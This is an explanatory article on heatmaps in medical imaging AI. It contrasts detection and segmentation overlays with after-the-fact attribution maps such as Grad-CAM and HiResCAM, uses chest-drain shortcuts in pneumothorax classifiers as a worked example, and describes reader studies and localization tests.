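# Heatmaps in medical imaging AI: a model's own detections compared with after-the-fact attribution maps

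## What the two kinds of heatmap show

A heatmap in medical imaging is a layer of colour that highlights part of a scan. Artificial intelligence software produces heatmaps in two ways. Some models detect lesions, and their heatmaps show what they found and where. This kind of heatmap is an output overlay, a term that also covers boxes and outlines. Other models give only a result for the whole image, such as a score of 0.92 for pneumonia. A separate calculation then estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the score, and the software colours the scan to show those estimates. This kind is an attribution map, which radiology papers more often call a saliency map. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, builds its map from the signals in a classifier's last layers.

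The two kinds of heatmap can look identical on screen. A red patch over the upper left lung could come from either, and a radiologist deciding whether to trust it has to check something different in each case.

### Classification, detection and segmentation

What a model can display depends first on what its developers trained it to output. A classifier returns one score for the whole image, or one per disease. A detector returns boxes, each with its own score. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the pixels it labels as diseased form a shape. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) compares the three on the same chest radiographs, where the training label for an image can be a simple "yes", a rectangle around the abnormality, or a mask that traces it.

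Boxes and masks become output overlays when software draws them on the scan. A classifier doesn't output a location, so people compute attribution maps for it. Classifiers are common largely because their labels are cheap. Saab and colleagues estimated that, at $100 an hour for a clinician's time, labeling 10,000 abnormal images with boxes would cost about $280 more than simple labels, and masks would cost about $12,200 more.

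A score becomes a diagnosis only when someone picks a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy cases above diseased ones. None of these measures takes location into account, so a classifier can have a high AUROC for reasons nobody has examined.

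### When each map is wrong

An output overlay marks where the model predicts a lesion, and it is wrong if there is no lesion there. An expert's outline, a CT scan or a biopsy can determine whether the prediction is correct without anyone looking inside the network.

An attribution map amounts to a claim that the highlighted region raised the model's score. The claim is wrong if the model did not use that region, even if the region contains a real lesion. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision. Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about language models, but imaging researchers also use its terms. They point to a way of checking such claims by erasing the parts that the map ranks highest and seeing whether the decision changes. An expert's outline cannot be used for this check, because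 it records where the disease is, not what the network responded to.

Attribution maps can also be computed for a detector, so the type of model does not determine the type of heatmap. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) computed them for a network that draws boxes around lesions on mammograms. The box and the map come from the same network, but either can be right while the other is wrong.

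### A collapsed lung and a chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On a radiograph, it can be as subtle as a thin line at the edge of the lung with a darker zone outside it. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and appears on the radiograph as a crisp bright line. Many pneumothorax patients in hospital archives already had a drain when they were imaged. Drains and pneumothorax therefore often appear together in the training data, and a network trained only to answer "yes" or "no" can do well by detecting the tubes.

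In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier trained on a public collection of chest films. A radiologist reviewed its errors, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test set for drains. Of the pneumothoraces, 80% had one. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on the cases that are more important to detect, since a patient with a drain is already under treatment and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

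Saab and colleagues isolated the effect by testing only on mismatched patients, those with a drain and no pneumothorax or a pneumothorax and no drain. Their classifier's score fell from 0.909 on the full test set to 0.455 on these patients. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found the same problem in a classifier trained on data they had deliberately skewed towards the drain. It scored 0.995 where drain and disease went together and 0.23 where they did not. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a smaller gap for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports. It scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, though some of the drain labels were wrong.

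Suppose a classifier relies almost entirely on the drain, and an ideal attribution method measures this reliance exactly. A segmentation model that makes no mistakes is run alongside the classifier on the same three patients.

| Radiograph | Correct segmentation overlay | Classifier's score | Faithful attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | On the air outside the lung | High (right) | On the drain |
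| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | Nothing | High (wrong) | On the drain |
| Collapsed lung, no drain yet | On the air outside the lung | Low (wrong) | No region that raises the score much |

Both systems give the right answer for the first patient, but only the patch on the drain shows that the classifier reached it in a way that will fail on another patient. A patch over the air would have looked better but would have misrepresented how this classifier reached its answer. The segmentation overlay cannot reveal the problem, however accurate it is, because it shows only where the air is.

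In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) computed maps for a pneumothorax classifier with Grad-CAM and with a second method built on the network's attention weights. On some images, both methods highlighted a chest drain instead of the pneumothorax. In *Automated Identification of Challenging Samples* (2024), two radiologists reviewed maps from a Grad-CAM variant and likewise found that a pneumothorax model focused on support devices. When a drain is the only evidence, the radiologist can reject the score as evidence about the lung, and then needs to look at the lung again. Wollek and colleagues argue that the radiologist can confidently reject the prediction itself, which goes slightly too far because the prediction in the first row of the table is correct.

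In the third row, the classifier misses the untreated patient, so a faithful attribution map has almost nothing to highlight. The map can therefore show the shortcut on patients who are already treated but not on the untreated patient it harms. Someone has to infer from the treated patients' maps that the classifier may miss untreated ones.

Real classifiers are also less clear-cut than the one in the table. When Kina and Petersen rescaled their classifier's scores separately for patients with and without drains, its AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. They conclude that the network had kept the diagnostic features all along. A faithful map of such a classifier might well highlight both the drain and the edge of the lung, to different degrees.

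Training on outlines can bring large gains, but a model trained this way can still use a chest drain as a clue. On the mismatched patients, Saab and colleagues got 0.720 from a model trained on boxes and 0.820 from one trained on masks. On a different set of radiographs, Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, got 0.84 from segmentation against 0.58 from a classifier. However, the tip of a drain can lie inside the pocket of air, and even when it doesn't, its position hints at where the air is, so a segmentation model can still benefit from using it. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained a system with an outline for every pneumothorax, and it still did better when the patient had a tube (0.892) than when the patient did not (0.831). An overlay in the right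 place is therefore good evidence about the patient, but it does not prove that the model ignored the drain.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and localization

Plausibility is how well a map matches what a clinician expects to see highlighted. Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model actually used. The patch on the drain is faithful but implausible. Some maps are plausible but unfaithful, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review by Aktas, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Durak, rates this case as more worrying because such a map looks just like a faithful one, so inspection will not catch it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

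*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states that "it is those implausible explanations that are really useful". A patch in an odd place may mean that the classifier uses something odd, or that the attribution method is unreliable. The same paper warns that nobody has a ground truth for faithfulness in deep networks. The drain example supports the remark about implausible explanations because separate evidence shows that the classifiers' accuracy drops when the drain is absent.

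Localization is how well a map's highlighted area matches the lesion that an expert marked. It directly tests whether an output overlay is right. For an attribution map, it measures something closer to plausibility, which is how Lago and colleagues use overlap with the known lesion. If a model relied on the drain, a faithful map would highlight the drain and score close to zero. Sometimes there is no lesion to match. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, point to models that predict breast cancer years ahead and may properly draw on the texture of the whole breast. They advise against judging all explanation methods by one generic criterion.

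### What readers do with a map

Researchers usually run a reader study to find out whether a map helps clinicians. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without some form of help, and sensitivity and specificity then measure the clinicians' performance, not the model's. In the study by Wollek and colleagues, three radiologists each read 110 radiographs with a pneumothorax and 50 without. With the model's prediction but no map, they recognised the pneumothorax in 211 of 330 readings (64% sensitivity) and correctly ruled one out in 126 of 150 (84% specificity).

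A heatmap can help people read images more accurately without faithfully showing how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

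Maps can also do harm through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. The second patient in the table has a healthy lung, a high score and a bright patch on the chest. A reader who sees only that the computer has marked something, and not that the colour follows the tube, may report a pneumothorax that is not there instead of discounting the score. A study can detect this harm only if its images include cases that the AI gets wrong.

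### Questions to put to any study

Titles and abstracts often use "heatmap" or "saliency map" without making clear which kind the readers saw. Four questions usually settle it.

1. What did the developers train the model to output? If the answer is one score per image, any coloured region must come from somewhere else. If it is boxes or masks, the region is probably an output overlay, though the detector of Lago and colleagues is a reminder to check.

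2. How did the researchers compute the map? It may be the model's own prediction or a calculation made afterwards. It may also be a simulated mark, a box or highlight that the researchers made themselves and presented as AI output. One study can mix these. The 160 images of Wollek and colleagues comprised 70 with Grad-CAM maps, 70 with attention maps, 10 with artificial maps based on expert outlines and 10 with random blurs.

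3. Does the score depend on the map? In the simplest method of Hooper and colleagues, the image counts as positive when the mask contains enough positive pixels, so wiping out the mask wipes out the verdict. Deleting a Grad-CAM picture leaves the classifier's score exactly where it was. Weakly supervised localization maps fall in between, because the model learns mainly from image-level labels and yet computes its score from the map.

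4. Did the readers see the same advice without the map? If one group reads unaided and the other gets a score and a map, any difference belongs to the package. Wollek and colleagues showed the prediction first and added the map afterwards, which separates the two, at the price that every reader had a second look at every radiograph. With a detector the separation takes more thought, since the box is itself the advice. The fair comparison there is with readers who learn that the model found something but not where.

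## How each kind of map is computed

Segmentation networks and detectors produce their overlays directly. Grad-CAM and similar methods start with a classifier's score and work backwards to a map. Some breast imaging systems compute a map first and derive the score from it.

### Segmentation: a probability for every pixel

Training a segmentation network starts with scans on which experts have traced the lesions. Software turns each outline into a mask, a grid the size of the scan with a 1 for every pixel inside the outline and a 0 for every pixel outside. The network takes in the scan and outputs a number s for each pixel. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts s into a probability p between 0 and 1.

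A loss function then measures how far the probabilities are from the mask. Cross-entropy, a common choice, adds −ln p for each lesion pixel and −ln(1 − p) for each healthy one. A lesion pixel with p = 0.8 adds 0.22, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights over many scans to reduce the total.

If a small lesion, such as a pneumothorax, fills 1% of a radiograph, a network that outputs zero everywhere still gets 99% of the pixels right. Developers therefore often add a loss that measures overlap, such as one minus the Dice score. The Dice score is twice the area that the prediction and the mask share, divided by the sum of their areas, so an empty prediction scores 0 however many healthy pixels it gets right.

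On a new scan, the software can show the probabilities as graded colours, or it can colour only the pixels above a threshold. If five neighbouring pixels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.1, the software colours three of them at a threshold of 0.5 and four at a threshold of 0.3. The edge of the overlay therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold. If no pixel exceeds a fixed threshold, the scan gets no colour.

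### Detection: boxes with scores

Many detectors start from a dense set of candidate boxes of different sizes, spread across the scan. For each candidate, the network outputs a score and four numbers for shifting and resizing the box. During training, software matches the candidates to the boxes that experts drew. It does this using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The loss penalises low scores on matched candidates, high scores on the rest, and badly placed edges.

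A detector usually places several candidate boxes on the same lesion. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the next highest remaining box. For example, two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted two pixels sideways, share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover together. Their IoU is 0.67, so with a limit of 0.5 only the higher-scoring box is kept. The same rule can delete a correct box when two lesions lie close together. The software then draws the remaining boxes whose scores pass a threshold, often with the score beside each box.

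### Grad-CAM: weighting the last feature maps

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, layer after layer. Its last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps or channels. Each grid has high numbers where the image contains a pattern its filters respond to. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121, a common network of this type, on chest radiographs of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last convolutional layer outputs 1,024 channels, each a grid of 10 by 10 cells.

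Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a way to turn such channels into a map for one class, such as pneumonia:

1. Run the image through the classifier. Keep the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and the raw score z for the class, before the network converts it to a probability.

2. Compute the gradient of z with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which z would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.

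3. Average the gradients of each channel over its grid of H by W cells. The average is the channel's weight: αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v), where the sum runs over all cells (u,v).

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero: L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v)).

The software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the scan, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and colours them. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to show only what supports the chosen class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other classes.

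Each cell of a 10 by 10 Grad-CAM grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 320 by 320 radiograph. Enlarging the grid to the size of the radiograph gives the highlighted patch a smooth outline, but that outline cannot trace the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

Rescaling has a more serious effect because it always gives the highest positive cell the strongest colour, even if the cell's value is tiny. For the untreated patient in the chest-drain example, it would stretch even very small positive values to full red. The same shade can therefore represent very different amounts of evidence in two patients.

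A classifier that scores several diseases has a separate map for each, so a display has to state which disease its map is for.

### The map adds up to the score

Many classifiers, including DenseNets and ResNets, end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the grid. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight w and adds a constant b, the bias:

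z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u,v)

For networks of this type, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, defined the class activation map, which applies the same weights to the channels before any averaging:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Adding up M over the whole grid gives Σₖ wₖ Σ Aₖ(u,v), because the order of addition makes no difference. The first equation contains the same double sum divided by HW. Subtracting b from z and multiplying by HW therefore gives

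Σ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

Zhou and colleagues pooled with sums instead of means and set the bias to zero, so the values in their map add up to the score.

In such a network, the gradient of z is wₖ/HW in every cell of channel k, so Grad-CAM's weight αₖ is also wₖ/HW. The Grad-CAM map is therefore M with its negative cells set to zero, divided by HW. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the two calculations agreed to within 0.00002, on maps whose highest value was 31.25.

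A 2 by 2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the network has two channels, with weights +1 and −1 and a bias of 0.

| Cell | Channel one | Channel two | M | Grad-CAM before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The channel means are 1 and 0.5, so z = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. M sums to 2, which equals 4 × (0.5 − 0). Grad-CAM keeps the top left cell and drops the bottom right one, which counted as evidence against the disease.

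If the number in channel two rises from 2 to 6, the score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the probability falls from 62% to 38%. The Grad-CAM picture doesn't change, so with a cut-off at 50%, a reader would see the same red patch beside a positive result and a negative one.

The identity also shows why a patch does not confirm a score. Whenever z is greater than b, M has a positive sum, so at least one cell is positive and Grad-CAM highlights something, whether the finding is correct or a false alarm. A radiologist who treats the patch as additional evidence of pneumonia is therefore counting the score twice.

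The patch's position adds information, as in the chest-drain example, because the score doesn't show where the evidence was. But a patch on the lung only weakly supports the score, because Chapagai and colleagues found that the evidence behind false alarms was usually within the chest too.

The identity does not apply to every classifier. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of square patches, often lack this kind of pooling step. Chapagai and colleagues also trained a vision transformer and computed Grad-CAM on its 20 by 20 grid of patches, but the values in that map need not add up to any particular number.

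### Highlighting places the model did not use

Some convolutional networks skip global average pooling and connect every cell of the last feature maps directly to the score. The same channel can then have a different weight in each cell, and Grad-CAM's averaging step erases these differences. Draelos and Carin identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) and proposed HiResCAM as a fix.

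Consider a single channel on a 2 by 2 grid, with activations of 3 at top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The weight is 1 at top left and 0 in the other three cells, with no bias, so the score is 3 and comes entirely from the top left. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.25, so both active cells get 0.75 and the same colour. If the weight at bottom right were −0.5, that cell would lower the score to 1.5, but Grad-CAM would still give both cells the same colour.

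HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

H(u,v) = Σₖ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v) × Aₖ(u,v)

In the example with weights of 1 and 0, it gives 3 at top left and 0 at bottom right. If a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the values of H add up to exactly z − b, so each cell's value is its contribution to the score. Draelos and Carin prove this from the structure of the network.

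With global average pooling, all gradients within a channel are equal, so averaging them loses no information. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce the same map if the software uses the last convolutional layer. The objection therefore does not apply to Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121. Draelos and Carin have no proof for either method when a network ends in several fully connected layers.

In two examples of lung abnormalities from a chest CT model, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. Both maps in each example came from the same model and scan, so a radiologist could have rejected a sound prediction because of the Grad-CAM map. The examples do not show how often this happens.

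Laypeople tended to favour Grad-CAM, the less faithful of the two methods. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps on everyday photographs, without naming the methods. For most types of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's patches to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's averaging can spread the colour over more of the object than the network used, which makes the map more plausible but less faithful.

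Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network in which part of the image had no influence on the score. They took a photograph classifier whose last feature maps had 14 rows and permanently cut the connections from the bottom nine. The network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the cut. They then gave it 200 images, each with two animals of the same kind, one in the strip at the bottom that could not affect the score.

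Grad-CAM highlighted that strip anyway. Its maps averaged 22.7 and 21.6 on the two halves of the test set, on a scale where 0 means no colour in the strip and a map spread evenly over the whole image would get about 49. HiResCAM averaged 0 on both halves. The network is artificial, and because it has several fully connected layers, the two methods are not guaranteed to match on it. Even so, the result shows that a patch highlighted by Grad-CAM did not necessarily affect the network's score.

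The same experiment shows that HiResCAM can mislead about which pixels influenced the model's output, even though its values are exact for cells of the feature map. Each cell in the last feature maps depends on a wide area of the image, so the five rows that remained connected still carried information from most of the picture. Only the bottom 24% of the pixels had no influence, but HiResCAM left the bottom 61% blank.

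### Integrated Gradients and occlusion

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, works on pixels directly. The user picks a baseline image x′, often a black one, and the software blends it into the scan x in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of the model's output F with respect to every pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients over the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the scan and the baseline at that pixel:

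IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a classifier gives the scan 0.92 and the black baseline image 0.02, the pixel values total 0.90. However, a correct total does not establish how much each pixel contributed. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that values computed along any other path from the baseline to the scan also have the correct total.

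The choice of baseline matters particularly in radiology. A pixel that is black in both the scan and the baseline has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however the model uses it. With a black baseline, the method therefore understates the importance of the dark air in a pneumothorax. Chapagai and colleagues used a related method, a version of SHAP that draws its baselines from real images, in their case 50 radiographs.

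Occlusion needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over an image and recording the classifier's output at each position. The map's value at each position is the drop in the score. If covering a chest drain lowers a pneumothorax score from 0.92 to 0.40, the map's value at the drain is 0.52.

Occlusion is a direct experiment on the model, but it requires many runs. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 320-pixel radiograph in steps of 16 pixels takes 361 runs. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps very similar to occlusion maps on their example photograph.

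Occlusion can also miss evidence that has a substitute. Suppose a classifier gives a high score if it detects either a drain or the edge of a collapsed lung. Covering one leaves the other visible, so the score barely changes and the map assigns both regions values close to zero. The grey square itself may also lower the score, because it makes the image unlike the real chest images the network was trained on.

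LIME, which Chapagai and colleagues also used, partly deals with substitutes by hiding many regions at once. It divides the scan into small regions, hides random combinations of them (1,000 in their study), and fits a linear formula that predicts the score based on which regions are visible. It then colours each region according to its weight in the formula.

### Weakly supervised maps that feed into the score

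To avoid the work of drawing outlines, some developers train on labels for whole images or breasts and build a map into the network. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one such network, the globally-aware multiple instance classifier (GMIC).

GMIC first runs a fairly small network on the whole mammogram, 2,944 by 1,920 pixels, to produce feature maps on a grid of 46 by 30 cells. One more layer turns these into two maps, one for benign and one for malignant findings, with a value between 0 and 1 in every cell. GMIC averages the highest t% of values in each map to get a first score. Training compares this score with the label, which doesn't include the cancer's position, and adds a penalty for every highlighted cell to keep the maps sparse.

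The developers chose t as a compromise between averaging all 1,380 cells, which would dilute a small lesion with background, and using only the highest cell, which would send the training signal through a single location and make learning slow and unstable.

GMIC's final score also depends on a second stage, in which the software uses the maps to choose small patches of the mammogram and a more powerful network examines them in detail. A final fusion layer combines the result with the feature maps from the first stage. The map therefore influences the final score through the choice of patches, but the score is not an average of the map, and the two can disagree.

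In the breast ultrasound system of Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), described in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings*, the score depends more directly on the map. The system computes a map of 8 by 8 cells for each ultrasound image and averages the highest-valued cells to score the image. The breast's score is a weighted average of its image scores. For example, if two images score 0.8 and 0.1 and have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the breast scores 0.59. Setting every cell of the malignancy maps to zero would make the malignancy score zero.

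The ten radiologists in that study did not see these maps. The researchers averaged each radiologist's rating with the AI's score afterwards, which gave the 37.3% reduction in false positives described in the abstract as achieved with the AI's help.

A map that produces the score can still rely on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, because training rewards any cell that helps predict the label. It therefore needs to be checked against the lesion, as an output overlay does, and for shortcuts, as an attribution map does.

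An ordinary classifier with global average pooling also has a map that determines its score, so the two kinds of map are less distinct than their names suggest. The score is the average of the full class activation map plus a bias. This no longer holds for the usual Grad-CAM display, which removes the negative cells and rescales the rest.

### A cancer on the map with a score of 0.087

*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) examines the detection of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. The researchers adapted GMIC to Australian mammograms and compared its results with those of 35 readers on the same 30 cases, ten of them cancers.

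The second case was a cancer that 62.9% of the readers identified. The model gave it a score of 0.087, well below the cut-off of 0.2, which the researchers had chosen because it worked best on these same 30 cases. Yet the model's map highlighted an area that overlapped the cancer on one of the two views of that breast.

GMIC can highlight a lesion and still give a low score for more than one reason. The fusion layer can lower the final score even when the first stage has highlighted the lesion. The pooling step can also dilute a small bright spot. Lewis and colleagues set t to 6%, or about 83 cells on the original grid. If ten of those cells had a value of 0.9 and the other 73 a value of 0.02, the pooled score would be only 0.13. If the software rescales each map before showing it, even a faint response will look strong. The published score and picture aren't enough to tell which of these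 happened.

This map could count as a hit in a test of localization, even though the case counts as a missed cancer in a test of the score. The map could have helped a radiologist only if the software displayed it, and a product that shows maps only for cases above the cut-off would have hidden it. If the product always showed maps, the radiologist would have seen the cancer marked alongside a low risk score and would have had to choose between the two.

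### What product and model names reveal

Commercial descriptions often do not explain how a map is computed. Lunit's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a brochure for its chest software, classes the product as computer-aided detection (CADe), meant to detect and localize findings. Radiologists can therefore judge its coloured regions as overlays of the software's output. The brochure does not explain whether the software computes these regions by segmentation, by pooling a weakly supervised map or in some other way, so readers cannot tell from it whether a region determines the score.

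The brochure describes two separate AI engines, one to detect abnormalities and one to identify normal radiographs. A map from the abnormality engine would therefore not explain the score the other engine uses to classify a radiograph as normal.

Technical names can also mislead readers about how a map is computed. GMIC has "multiple instance" in its name, and its network produces the map itself. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* also describes a multiple-instance model, but its coloured maps come from Grad-CAM. The paper presents them as a way to audit the model and states that they do not establish that the network localized the confirmed cancer.

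### Boxes beside generated reports

A vision-language model can write a radiology report from a scan and draw a box around each finding. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the scan and the tokens before it. Developers can also represent the corners of a box as tokens, so a model trained on reports that link sentences to boxes learns to output "small left pneumothorax" together with four coordinates.

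Such a box is an output overlay, and an expert can check it against the scan. A box printed beside a sentence also appears to show what the system based the sentence on, but whether it does depends on how the developers built the system.

A sentence can depend on a box's coordinates only if the model writes the coordinates first. Even then it doesn't have to, because the model still has access to the whole scan. A stricter design uses a detector to select a region and passes only that region's features to the part that writes the text. The sentence then has no other source of information about the scan, although those features may contain information from pixels outside the box.

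If a system writes the box before the sentence, researchers can test whether the sentence depends on the box. They replace the box's coordinates with those of a healthy area, leave the scan unchanged, and let the model continue. If it still writes "small left pneumothorax", the box did not determine the sentence. A second test, covering the pixels inside the original box, shows whether the sentence depends on that part of the scan. A model could pass the second test and fail the first if it used the right part of the lung to write the sentence but ignored the coordinates it had just written.

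## Tests of attribution maps without clinicians

Researchers can test an attribution map without asking clinicians to read cases with it. Localization tests compare the map with an expert's outline of the lesion. Faithfulness tests alter the image or the network and measure how the score or the map changes.

### How often the brightest point falls on the lesion

The simplest localization test is the pointing game, in which software finds the highest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies on the lesion. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues ran it on Grad-CAM maps from their DenseNet-121 and vision transformer. They had trained both networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on other patients from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of a radiograph with one possible finding, such as pneumonia, counted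 as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network.

Only some of these findings had expert outlines. For 520 findings on the Stanford radiographs, a separate group of radiologists had also marked the single most representative point, so they could be scored on the same test as the maps. The radiologists hit the finding 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Grad-CAM on the DenseNet and 38.1% on the transformer.

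Hit rates for individual findings varied widely around these averages. The DenseNet's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts on the NIH radiographs, but on the Hanoi radiographs they hit 5.3% of pleural thickenings, thin bands along the lining of the lung. The transformer's maps did not hit any pneumothorax on the NIH radiographs. An enlarged heart fills much of the lower chest and lies in roughly the same place in every patient, so a dot at a fixed position would often hit it too.

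The 520 findings come from CheXlocalize, a benchmark that a Stanford team built and published in 2022. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew outlines for comparison. Of the seven attribution methods the team compared with these three radiologists, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best. Averaged over ten findings, its hit rate was still 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and the overlap of its highlighted area with the reference outline was 24.0% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and in general for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), Grad-CAM's areas overlapped the reference better than the radiologists' outlines did. Chapagai and colleagues' networks were trained on a different hospital's images, and their results confirm the overall gap.

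In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (2024), Cerekci, Alis and colleagues found lower hit rates on mammograms. They collected mammograms from 1,496 women with cancer and 1,496 without, and trained a classifier on three quarters of them, using labels that showed whether cancer was present but not where. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers. A map counted as a hit if its peak fell in a box or within a small margin around it. On the remaining women, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.41, and two related methods, Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM++, had rates of 0.35 and 0.30.

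When Cerekci and colleagues counted only the 69% of cancers that the classifier had found, the scores were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.31, almost the same as before. The classifier's failure to find the rest therefore explains little of the maps' misses. The study's design may have contributed to them. The network received the two views of a breast, one from above and one from the side, as two channels of a single input. An ordinary network of this type mixes its channels in the first layer, so Grad-CAM produces one grid for both views, although the cancer can lie in a different place on each.

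### Chance levels and dense breasts

A random point sometimes lands on the lesion, more often when the lesion is large. Localization scores therefore need to be compared with a chance level, the score that a map with no information would get. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, calculated one for every image. Dense breasts contain a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue, which can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. Jaheen tested whether attribution maps also locate cancers less well in these breasts.

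Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on digitized film mammograms. The test covered 1,345 views with a cancer, including 632 of dense breasts, and each classifier was tested only on patients whose images it had not trained on. A map scored a hit if its peak was within 5 mm of the cancer. If the cancer and this margin fill 8% of the breast, for example, a random point in the breast has an 8% chance of being a hit.

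Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% of those in non-dense breasts. Lesion size does not explain the difference, because a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts.

Jaheen's second score, the energy lift, uses the whole map instead of its peak. It compares the map's average value on the lesion with its average value on the rest of the breast:

λ = log₂ [(E/m) / ((1 − E)/(1 − m))]

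Here E is the lesion's share of the map's total and m is its share of the breast's area. Jaheen also blends in a small amount of a uniform map so that the score stays finite when the lesion gets no colour. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion fills 2% of the breast and gets 4% of the map's total, the ratio is (0.04/0.02)/(0.96/0.98) = 2.04, or about 1 bit.

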